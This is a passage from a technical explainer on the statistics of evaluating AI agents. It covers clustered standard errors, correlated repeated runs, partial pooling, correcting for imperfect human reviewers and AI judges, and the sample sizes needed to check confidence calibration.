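Even so, Mansfield and Wayman recommend collecting several attempts from each person, because finding a new volunteer takes much more effort than asking an existing one to try again. In their example, the same effort yields either 240 people with one attempt each or 200 people with six. The 1,200 attempts are equivalent to 1,200 / (1 + 5*ρ*) independent ones, which is more than 240 if the correlation *ρ* is below 0.8. They advise recruiting as many people as practicable first, then spreading each person's attempts over different days if possible. A team checking an agent can likewise cover as many sessions as possible and check several actions that are far apart in each.

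### Clustered standard errors

When a sample contains errors, the team can estimate the effect of clustering from the data. Evan Miller of Anthropic, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. If cluster *c* contains *m*꜀ decisions and *x*꜀ errors, the formula for an error rate comes down to

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c (x_c - m_c\,\hat p)^2}$$

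Each term is based on the squared difference between the number of errors in a cluster and the number expected at the overall rate. If errors bunch together, a few clusters have far more than expected, and squaring gives those differences heavy weight.

Suppose the 200 cases that belonged with a person came from 20 sessions of ten cases each, and the agent missed 20 of them.

| Where the 20 misses fell | Standard error | Effective sample size |
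|---|---|---|
| None in 7 sessions, one in 8, two in 3, three in 2 | 2.1 points | 200 |
| Five in each of 4 sessions | 4.5 points | 45 |
| Ten in each of 2 sessions | 6.7 points | 20 |

The estimate is 10% in every row, and the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points each time.

Miller applied the method to real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 9, so the test's 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. The threefold gap on DROP comes from different questions about a shared passage, although *evalci*, a software implementation of the method, attributes it to repeated sampling of the same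 item.

The method needs many clusters because it uses them to estimate the variation between clusters. In the last row of the table, all the misses come from two sessions, and the usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors runs from −3% to 23%. With no errors, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors on simulated data in which each task had its own success rate. In small datasets, the resulting confidence intervals contained the true overall rate less often than they should. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method designed for such data.

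Whether decisions are clustered also depends on whose errors the team is counting. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, each of 1,053 testers saw one dangerous command, so the testers' decisions were probably close to independent. The classifier judged the same commands, and Anthropic doesn't say how many were distinct. If there were only 50, with a correlation of 0.5 between judgments of the same command, the classifier's 1,053 decisions would give as much information as about 95 independent ones. The interval for its 11% miss rate would then be roughly 6% to 19%, instead of the 9% to 13% it would be if all 1,053 were independent.

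### How alike repeated runs are

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between runs on the same question, in most cases by running agents 64 times on each question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. GPT-4o ran 64 times on each of the 53 questions in the easiest level of one test, for a total of 3,392 runs. With a correlation of 0.56, those runs were equivalent to about 93 independent ones. The reported 95% interval for its accuracy was therefore wide, from 14.0% to 31.4%. Treating every run as independent, as one formula in the paper does, would have given an interval of about 21% to 24%.

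The correlation varies between agents and tasks, so a team can't just use a published value for its own agent. On the hardest level of the same test, the correlation was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. Estimates from few runs also tended to be too high. With only two runs per question, the estimate for GPT-4o would have been 0.43.

For a fixed number of runs, using more questions gives a more precise estimate than running each question more times. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that spreading 400 runs over 100 questions instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68%. Their example assumes a correlation of about 0.83 between runs of the same question, but even at 0.3 the reduction is 61%.

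The spread between repeated runs of a whole test can give a false sense of precision. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, and another solved 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If every run had used 500 new tasks, both standard deviations would have been about 2.1 points. The observed ones are smaller because the same easy tasks succeed and the same hard tasks fail in most runs. They imply correlations of about 0.5 and 0.7, by the formula

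$$\text{SD}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{500}$$

A team that used the 1.1 points as its standard error would therefore understate its uncertainty about new tasks by about half. The runs also differed from one another, even at temperature 0, a setting that in theory makes a model's output deterministic.

Newer agents can be much more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It completed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times, and six tasks never. The correlation between attempts at the same task is about 0.93, so the 250 attempts provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. The 32 failures would satisfy the Rule of 30 if they were independent, but 30 of them came from the same six tasks.

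Repeated runs of a long task can give very different results. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another, although both began from the same state. The paper attributes such differences to early choices that affect everything after them. These are selected cases, so they can't be used to estimate the correlation, but they show that it need not be high.

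If the correlation in Trajectory Labs' test were between 0.30 and 0.93, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be between about 1.0% and 3.4%. This is only a guess, because the measured correlations come from task completion, and resistance to attacks may vary differently between runs.

### Actions of different kinds

Sessions are interchangeable, so nobody needs an error rate for a particular one. Types of action are not interchangeable, because a wrong deletion can do far more harm than a wrong look-up. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random actions, each from a different session, and find 17 errors.

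| Action | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ups | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Messages | 250 | 5 | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Refunds | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Payments | 30 | 0 | 0% | 2.3% |
| Deletions | 20 | 3 | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 17 | 1.7% | |

The overall rate of 1.7% is accurate for the mixture but badly misleading about deletions.

Separate estimates avoid this but need many more checks. A rough estimate for each of the five types takes 30 errors per type, or 150 errors in total instead of 30. If 15% of deletions are wrong, the team would need to check about 200 deletions to find 30 errors. A random sample of all actions would have to include about 10,000 to contain that many deletions, so the team should sample deletions separately. With the current data, the 95% Wilson interval for the deletion error rate is 5% to 36%, and finding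 no errors in 30 payments is compatible with an error rate as high as 9.5%.

Partial pooling is a compromise between one overall rate and five separate ones. A hierarchical model assumes that the true rates of the different types come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution together with the rates. Bowyer and colleagues' model for clustered tasks has this structure. Suppose the common distribution is a Beta curve with average *μ* and concentration *d*, where a large *d* means that the types are much alike. After *x* errors in *n* checks of one type, the estimate for that type is

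$$\frac{x + d\mu}{n+d} = \frac{n}{n+d}\cdot\frac{x}{n} + \frac{d}{n+d}\cdot\mu$$

The model in effect adds *d* decisions with the average error rate *μ* to each type. The last column of the table uses *μ* = 3% and *d* = 100, which fit these data well. The estimate for look-ups hardly changes, because the 600 observed decisions far outnumber the 100 added ones. Only 30 payments were observed, so their estimate rises from an implausible 0% to 2.3%.

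Public institutes have begun to promote such models for testing AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has developed HiBayES, a framework for results with several levels, such as repeated runs of each question, with questions grouped by subject area. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST paper, shows that related models can also estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source.

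The same calculation lowers the estimate for deletions from 15% to 5%. If three errors in 20 were bad luck, this is an improvement. But if the agent does get 15% of deletions wrong, the lower estimate obscures the most important fact in the table, and the 95% credible interval, 1.9% to 9.5%, excludes the true rate. The model treats the five types as interchangeable before the data arrive, but a team may have good reason to think that deletions are harder.

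The size of the adjustment also depends on *d*, which is hard to estimate from only five types. In this example, the data are less than twice as likely under the best-fitting common distribution as under a single error rate for all five types. With *μ* still at 3%, the estimate for deletions is 9% if *d* is 20 and 3.2% if *d* is 1,000. A full Bayesian analysis would include this uncertainty and give a wider interval, but with so few types the result would depend heavily on the prior for *d*.

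Partial pooling is therefore best suited to types of action with similar consequences, such as different kinds of message. For deletions and payments, it is safer to collect a separate sample and report the raw counts with their own interval. Even after 200 checked deletions with 30 errors, the pooled model would estimate an error rate of 11% at the settings above, although the deletions alone would be enough for a rough estimate of 15%.

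## What if the reviewer or the AI judge is sometimes wrong?

Every count so far assumes that we know which decisions were errors. In practice, the labels come from a human reviewer or an AI judge, which is a language model that reads the record of a decision and marks it right or wrong. Both make mistakes, and when an agent rarely errs, mistaken labels can outnumber its real errors.

### What a faulty reviewer reports

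A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer marks as wrong, and the reviewer's specificity is the share of right decisions marked as right. (Earlier these terms described the agent's own escalations. Here they describe whoever checks the agent.) If the true error rate is *p*, the reviewer reports the rate

$$q = \text{Se}\,p + (1-\text{Sp})(1-p)$$

Suppose the agent errs on 1% of decisions, and the reviewer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Among 10,000 decisions, the reviewer marks as errors 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 198 of the 9,900 right ones. The observed error rate is 288 in 10,000, or 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported errors are false alarms.

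More labels from the same reviewer don't remove this bias. With 1,000 decisions the 95% interval would be about 2.0% to 4.1%, and with 100,000 it would be 2.8% to 3.0%. Neither interval contains the true rate, and the larger sample makes the wrong estimate look more certain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that correctly labelled 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Ordinary 95% intervals from 1,000 of its labels almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled.

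A specificity of 98% may be optimistic even for people. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents as successes or failures. On the runs that two experts labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time. If both were equally accurate and erred independently, each was right about 94% of the time. A reviewer who wrongly marked 6% of right decisions would bury a 1% error rate. (The experts discussed their disagreements, so the final labels are probably better than this.)

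Automatic checks did worse on the same runs. The most precise of 12 AI judges was wrong about 30% of the runs it labeled successful, and the benchmarks' own fixed rules missed 44% of the successful runs. For agents that operate phones, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports an accuracy of 90.9% for the best judge.

Reducing false alarms takes little work, because a second reviewer needs to check only the decisions the first one marked as errors. In the example, that is 288 decisions instead of 10,000. If the second reviewer is equally accurate and errs independently, 81 real errors and 4 false alarms remain, for an observed rate of 0.85%. *Catching One in Five* reports that reviewers raised 147 suspected problems in one batch of an ordering agent's conversations, and a second check designed to refute them confirmed 85.

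### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity are known, the formula for the observed rate can be solved for the true one. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *q* = *p*(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), so

$$p = \frac{q + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. Applied to the example, it gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88, which is 1%.

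The denominator is called Youden's index, *J*. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who flags right and wrong decisions equally often, because such a reviewer's labels contain no information about the error rate. *J* can be 0 even when sensitivity is high. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in an agent's correct runs and showed a judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It saw the same text for the clean runs, so it flagged them equally often and *J* was zero.

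The correction also fails if a judge never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* describes an automatic gate that passed all 100 conversations in a batch where people found 23 defects. With an observed rate of 0%, a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

For rare errors, the result depends mostly on specificity. The table shows what a team would conclude from the observed 2.88% under different assumptions about the reviewer.

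| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% (both correct) | 1.0% |
| 90% | 99% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 97% | −0.1% |
| 80% | 98% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 98% | 0.9% |

Misjudging the reviewer's specificity by one percentage point changes the corrected error rate by about 1.1 points, which is more than the rate itself. By comparison, a ten-point mistake about sensitivity changes it by only about 0.1 points. Specificity matters more because the reviewer can raise a false alarm on any of the 99% of decisions that are correct, but can miss an error only on the 1% that are wrong.

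Estimating a specificity of 98% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 decisions known to be right (by the planning formula for a proportion, 1.96² × 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.005²). Even then, the corrected error rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. If people have to establish which decisions were right, they could use the same effort to check 3,000 random decisions and count the errors, which already gives a rough estimate of the error rate.

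Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate when both accuracies are estimates. With *n* decisions labelled by the reviewer, *m* known errors and *r* decisions known to be right, it is

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{r}\right]$$

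In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's specificity, which an earlier study had estimated from only 32 women without HIV.

Many published intervals ignore the uncertainty in the test's estimated accuracy. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that the usual method treats the test's accuracy as known exactly and often yields negative rates. Rogan and Gladen's own interval allows for estimated accuracies, but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that it performs poorly because it relies on a bell-curve approximation. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds artificial successes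 and failures to each count, much as the Agresti–Coull interval does. Its coverage stayed close to 95% in their simulations.

### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, which tested its classifier on 1,053 dangerous commands, also measured how often people catch them. A research vendor recruited paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study, and recorded whether each one approved a dangerous command that was placed in the session but never allowed to run.

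| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, with a 95% Wilson interval of 11.6% to 15.8%. The classifier caught 89.0%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, even if many testers saw the same command.

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't give the counts behind these figures, so their confidence intervals are unknown. The drop fits the idea that approval becomes a habit, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest.

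The study's design limits how the 13.6% can be used. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, although they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Each saw only one dangerous command, of an obvious kind. The study measured sensitivity but did not report how often testers refused harmless commands. It also tested quick approvals in the middle of other work, so it is weak evidence about reviewers whose only task is to check decisions carefully. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so the same people may pay much more attention to a different kind of question.

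Even with these limits, the study is strong evidence against using routine approvals as ground truth. A team that scored the classifier against the testers' choices would have counted 800 of the 937 correct blocks as needless. It would also have measured a miss rate of 4.2% (6 of the 143 commands that testers refused) instead of 11%.

The estimated miss rate is too low because people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. A test set built from refused actions, as Anthropic's set of 52 partly was, therefore tends to understate the miss rate.

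The Rogan–Gladen correction can't produce a reliable error rate from approval data. Suppose 1% of the actions shown to users were dangerous, users caught 13.6% of those, and they rejected 3% of all actions. Only one rejection in 22 would then concern a dangerous action. *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) would be about 0.11, so an error of one percentage point in the assumed specificity would move the corrected rate by about nine percentage points.

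### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

A team can use an AI judge without knowing its sensitivity or specificity if careful reviewers also label a random sample of the same agent's decisions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the error rate according to the judge and subtract the judge's average mistake, which they measure on the human-labelled sample:

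$$\hat p = \hat q_N - (\hat q_n - \hat p_n)$$

Here *q̂*_N is the share of the *N* decisions without human labels that the judge marks wrong. In the sample of *n* decisions with human labels, the judge marks a share *q̂*_n wrong and people mark a share *p̂*_n wrong. If the judge marks 2.9% of 30,000 unlabeled decisions wrong, and in a labeled sample of 3,000 it marks 3.0% wrong and people mark 1.1% wrong, the estimated error rate is 2.9% − (3.0% − 1.1%) = 1.0%.

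The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that the sample is random and the human labels are right. Its precision does depend on the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance for yes-or-no labels, which can be written as

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{d-(q-p)^2}{n} + \frac{q(1-q)}{N}, \qquad d = p(1-\text{Se}) + (1-p)(1-\text{Sp})$$

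where *d* is the share of decisions on which the judge and the people disagree. Human labels alone have variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. When the judge has labelled very many decisions, the term with *N* vanishes, and for rare errors the method saves labels only if the judge disagrees with people less often than the agent errs. A judge with the accuracy of the reviewer in the example disagrees with them on 2.1% of decisions while the agent errs on 1%. Using it this way would double the number of human labels needed.

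Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge a weight *λ*:

$$\hat p = \hat p_n + \lambda(\hat q_N - \hat q_n), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{human}, \text{judge})}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(\text{judge})}$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With the best weight *λ**, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1-\frac{R^2}{1+n/N}\right)$$

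where *R*² is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In large samples this is never worse than human labels alone. In the example *λ** is about 0.31 and *R*² is 0.27, so the judge can save at most 27% of the labels.

The table gives approximate results from these formulas, assuming the judge has 90% sensitivity and has labelled an unlimited number of decisions. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, people label a random sample to estimate the judge's accuracy.

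| Method | Error rate 1%, specificity 98% | Error rate 1%, specificity 99.9% | Error rate 10%, specificity 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2,980 | 2,980 | 270 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 7,880 | 700 | 100 |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | 6,150 | 600 | 85 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 2,160 | 570 | 75 |

The smallest numbers are optimistic, because a sample of 570 decisions with a 1% error rate contains only about six errors, too few for the bell-curve approximation behind the intervals or for a reliable estimate of the best weight. But specificity clearly determines whether a judge saves four fifths of the labels or only a quarter. Even a good test may not show which kind of judge a team has. When Mohammadi told the judge to check every step, it caught all the faults of those four types and flagged none of 100 clean runs, but that result is still compatible with a false-alarm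 rate of up to 3.6%.

Lee and colleagues found that a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, after the Rogan–Gladen correction, beats human labels alone only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. If both are 99%, the range starts at about 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough to beat human labels alone at any true rate, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

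The judge doesn't have to label endless decisions to provide most of the saving. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning. If a study would need *n** human labels without a judge, and the judge labels *N* decisions in all, the number of human labels needed is

$$n = \frac{N}{1+\dfrac{N/n^*-1}{1-R^2}}$$

As *N* grows, this falls towards *n*(1 − *R*²). In Kim's example, with an *R*² of 0.7 and 2,000 judged cases, the number of human labels needed falls from 200 to 65, close to the minimum of 60. For the 1% error rate and 98% specificity above, 30,000 judged decisions reduce the number of human labels needed from 2,980 to about 2,220. The value of *R*² has to come from a pilot study.

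### When a judge's error rates don't carry over

Prediction-powered inference requires new human labels for every agent. The Rogan–Gladen correction seems to need them only once, because a team could measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on one agent and reuse them for the next. Lee and colleagues show that this works when the true error rate changes, assuming the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Under those conditions, prediction-powered inference with old labels becomes biased.

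*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, November 2026) explains why a judge's error rates may differ from one agent to another. Some trajectories, the records of an agent's actions and outputs, may be harder to assess than others. Suppose a judge correctly passes 99% of right decisions in short trajectories and 95% in long ones. Its specificity, the overall share of right decisions it passes, is 98% for an agent with 75% short trajectories and 97% for an agent with equal numbers of each. This happens even though the judge hasn't changed and isn't told which agent it is assessing.

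If the accuracies are Se₀ and Sp₀ for the old agent and Se₁ and Sp₁ for the new one, the corrected rate is wrong by

$$\frac{p(\text{Se}_1-\text{Se}_0) + (1-p)(\text{Sp}_0-\text{Sp}_1)}{\text{Se}_0+\text{Sp}_0-1}$$

even with unlimited data. With a sensitivity of 90% for both agents and a true error rate of 1%, the drop from 98% to 97% adds 1.1 points, so the new agent appears to err twice as often as it does.

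Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of the AgentRewardBench data. In that analysis, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause of this drop, since long trajectories probably also come from harder tasks. Correcting each agent's success rate with the judges' error rates on the other agents left biases of between −19 and +10 points.

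The best evidence from real agents comes from coding agents, whose work can be checked by running tests. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of successive agent versions on 250 programming tasks. All three judges in the main analysis had different error rates for different agents, even on the same tasks with the same outcome. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed solutions from more capable agents, perhaps because those failures look more convincing. Correcting a new version's score with the judge's error rates for the old version raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase is sampling noise, which the correction also magnifies when it divides by *J*.

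Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with exam questions. One judge's *J* on biology answers was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. In that subject, a correction using shared error rates could indicate with high confidence that the less accurate model was the better one. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before sharing error rates, which reduces the saving from sharing.

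Another possible fix is to measure the judge's accuracy separately for each kind of trajectory, but this takes a lot of data. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated trajectories into 48 kinds by length, task and use of tools. With 600 human labels, only 21% of the new agent's trajectories were of a kind with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800 labels, 80% were, but the average error of the estimate was still 7.7 points.

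Their protocol instead starts with a random audit of each agent's own trajectories. The team fixes the population of tasks, then has people label a pilot sample in which every trajectory had a known chance of selection. The pilot shows where the judge is unreliable, and a second round of labels can concentrate there. A statistical model predicts each outcome from the judge's verdict and the features of the trajectory, and the human labels correct the predictions:

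$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}(Y_i-\hat m_i)\right]$$

Here *θ̂* is the estimated success rate over *n* trajectories, *m̂*ᵢ is the predicted chance of success, *Y*ᵢ is the human label, *R*ᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the trajectory and 0 otherwise, and *φ*ᵢ is the chance that a person would label it. The estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong, as long as the prediction for a trajectory never uses that trajectory's own label. Teams that check the results repeatedly need a different kind of interval, which the protocol also provides.

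If nobody can label the new agent's work, the protocol reports a range for the trajectories that the old labels don't cover. In one example, the range was 44.5% to 64.5% and the true success rate was 52.5%, while extrapolating from short trajectories gave 43.1%. Adding more judges is a weak substitute for labels, because judges often share mistakes. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority can increase the bias, because the majority answer is wrong even more often on trajectories the judge usually gets wrong.

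In a simulated comparison of four agents, the reused Rogan–Gladen correction was off by up to 24.5 points. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, the bias stayed below 0.3 points and the intervals contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time. The benchmark was designed to make the judge's errors vary with the trajectory, so these figures illustrate the danger but don't show how common it is. Ameur and colleagues have not yet tested the protocol with live judges, and the protocol still treats the human labels as correct.

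Auditing the agent's own work removes the bias but may not save many labels. Li combined judge and human labels to compare two versions on 80 labelled tasks. The interval was only 5% narrower than with human labels alone, which is equivalent to needing about 10% fewer labels.

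## How many outcomes does it take to check a confidence score?

A confidence score is a separate prediction for each decision, and scores are calibrated if they match how often decisions are right. Checking calibration takes more data than estimating a single error rate, because the team has to divide the errors it finds among the different scores. In the running example, the agent takes 9,520 actions alone in a month, and 20 of them are errors. If the team sorts these actions by score into ten equal groups, each group contains two errors on average. Two errors in 952 actions are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.03% to 0.76%.

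### Average agreement, slope and curve

Doctors have long used scores that predict a patient's risk, and medical statisticians have worked out how to check them. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) describes checks at three levels of detail.

Average agreement compares the number of observed errors with the number that the scores imply. If 1,000 decisions have an average confidence of 95%, the scores imply 50 errors. If reviewers find 80, the ratio of observed to expected errors is 1.6. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee calibrated scores, because scores that are too high on some decisions can offset scores that are too low on others.

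The calibration slope shows whether the scores are too extreme. Write *r*ᵢ for the predicted chance that decision *i* is wrong (one minus its confidence), and logit(*x*) for the log odds, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The team fits the model

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{decision } i \text{ is wrong}) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(r_i)$$

where *β* is the slope. Calibrated scores have *α* = 0 and *β* = 1. If *α* is 0 but *β* is only 0.5, the agent is right on 91% of the decisions scored 99% and 67% of those scored 80%.

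The calibration curve plots the share of correct decisions at each score, without assuming a formula for its shape. It can reveal faults that the other two checks miss, such as overconfidence that occurs only at scores near 90%.

Snell and colleagues calculated sample sizes for checking a score that predicts deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. About 22% of the patients had one. Estimating the ratio of observed to expected cases to within about 10%, at 95% confidence, would require 302 patients with clots. Estimating the calibration slope to within 0.1 would require 531. They expected that estimating the calibration curve precisely over the whole range of scores would require still more. The figure of 302 is close to the result of the simple formula for relative precision, (1.96 / 0.1)² × 0.78 = 300, because checking average agreement is the same task as estimating an error rate.

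*Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) shows that whether the slope is harder to estimate than average agreement depends on how well the scores separate the two outcomes. The usual measure of this separation is the C-statistic, or AUROC. For an agent, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong decision has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The table applies the paper's results for an outcome rate of 10% to agent errors. The estimates of the slope and of average agreement each have a standard error of 0.15, or a margin of about 0.3 at 95% confidence.

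| C-statistic | Errors needed for average agreement | Errors needed for the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 51 | 202 |
| 0.72 | 53 | 86 |
| 0.80 | 58 | 51 |

For calibrated scores, their approximate formula for the number of decisions needed to estimate the slope is

$$n = \frac{1}{\text{SE}^2}\left[\frac{1}{2p(1-p)\,z_C^2} + 2\right]$$

where *p* is the error rate and *z*_C is the point below which a share *C* of the standard bell curve lies. At a C-statistic of 0.55, the formula gives about 15,700 decisions, including nearly 1,600 errors. If right and wrong decisions receive almost the same scores, the data contain little information about the slope.

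### Why perfect scores look imperfect

Papers on AI usually report a single number instead, the expected calibration error (ECE). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes it among its measures of agent reliability. The calculation sorts *n* decisions into *B* bins by score. If bin *b* contains *n*_b decisions with an average confidence of *c̄*_b, and a share *ȳ*_b of them are right, then

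$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\right|$$

An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by an average of 5 percentage points.

Small samples make the ECE too large. Suppose that an agent is right 80% of the time and its scores, all close to 80%, are perfectly calibrated. With 200 decisions in ten bins of 20, the share right in each bin has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or 8.9 percentage points. The average absolute deviation of a bell curve is about 0.8 standard errors, so a typical bin is about 7 points off by chance. The ECE ignores the sign of these differences, so bins that are too high don't cancel out bins that are too low. The table shows the average ECE of this perfectly calibrated agent, in percentage points.

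| Decisions | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Spreading the scores more widely changes little. If they range evenly from 60% to 100%, the average ECE with 200 decisions and ten bins is still between 6 and 7 points. A team that compares two agents on different numbers of decisions could therefore conclude that the one with more data is better calibrated, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

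Using fewer bins reduces this bias but can hide real errors. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that the true calibration error of binned scores is never larger than that of the original scores and can be much smaller. If an agent is overconfident at 82% and underconfident at 88%, a bin from 80% to 90% may look perfect because the two errors cancel. In their test of an image classifier whose scores had already been corrected by a standard method, the calibration error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

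Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from weather forecasting. It applies to the squared calibration error, which averages the squared differences instead of the absolute ones. In each bin, chance adds about *ȳ*_b(1 − *ȳ*_b)/*n*_b to the squared difference, so the corrected estimate subtracts this amount:

$$\hat{\mathcal E}^2 = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\bar y_b-\bar c_b)^2-\frac{\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

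Without the correction, chance adds *Bp*(1 − *p*)/*n* on average, where *p* is the share of decisions that are right. For 200 decisions and ten bins that is 0.008, equivalent to a calibration error of 8.9 points. The correction reduces this average to zero. The remaining random variation is positive in some bins and negative in others, so it grows only with the square root of the number of bins.

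The number of decisions needed follows the same pattern. To estimate the squared error to within half its value, the plain estimate needs decisions in proportion to *B*, while the corrected one needs them in proportion to √*B* (ignoring logarithmic factors). With 100 bins, these factors are 100 and 10. The correction is not enough when the sample is very small. In the example with 200 decisions, the remaining variation is about 0.0036, so a true calibration error of 5 points, whose square is 0.0025, would be hard to detect.

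A team can also test only whether the scores are compatible with perfect calibration. It can simulate outcomes as if every score were correct, compute the ECE of each simulated dataset, and check whether the observed ECE is unusually large by comparison. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) studies how many decisions such yes-or-no tests need. It measures miscalibration by roughly how far the scores would have to move, on average, to become calibrated. Telling perfectly calibrated scores from scores at least *ε* away takes a number of decisions proportional to 1/*ε*². Tests based on common binned measures need at least about 1/*ε*^2.5. For *ε* = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 decisions compared with 100,000. Hardly any real scores are perfectly calibrated, so with enough data such a test will reject almost all of them, including those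 good enough to use.

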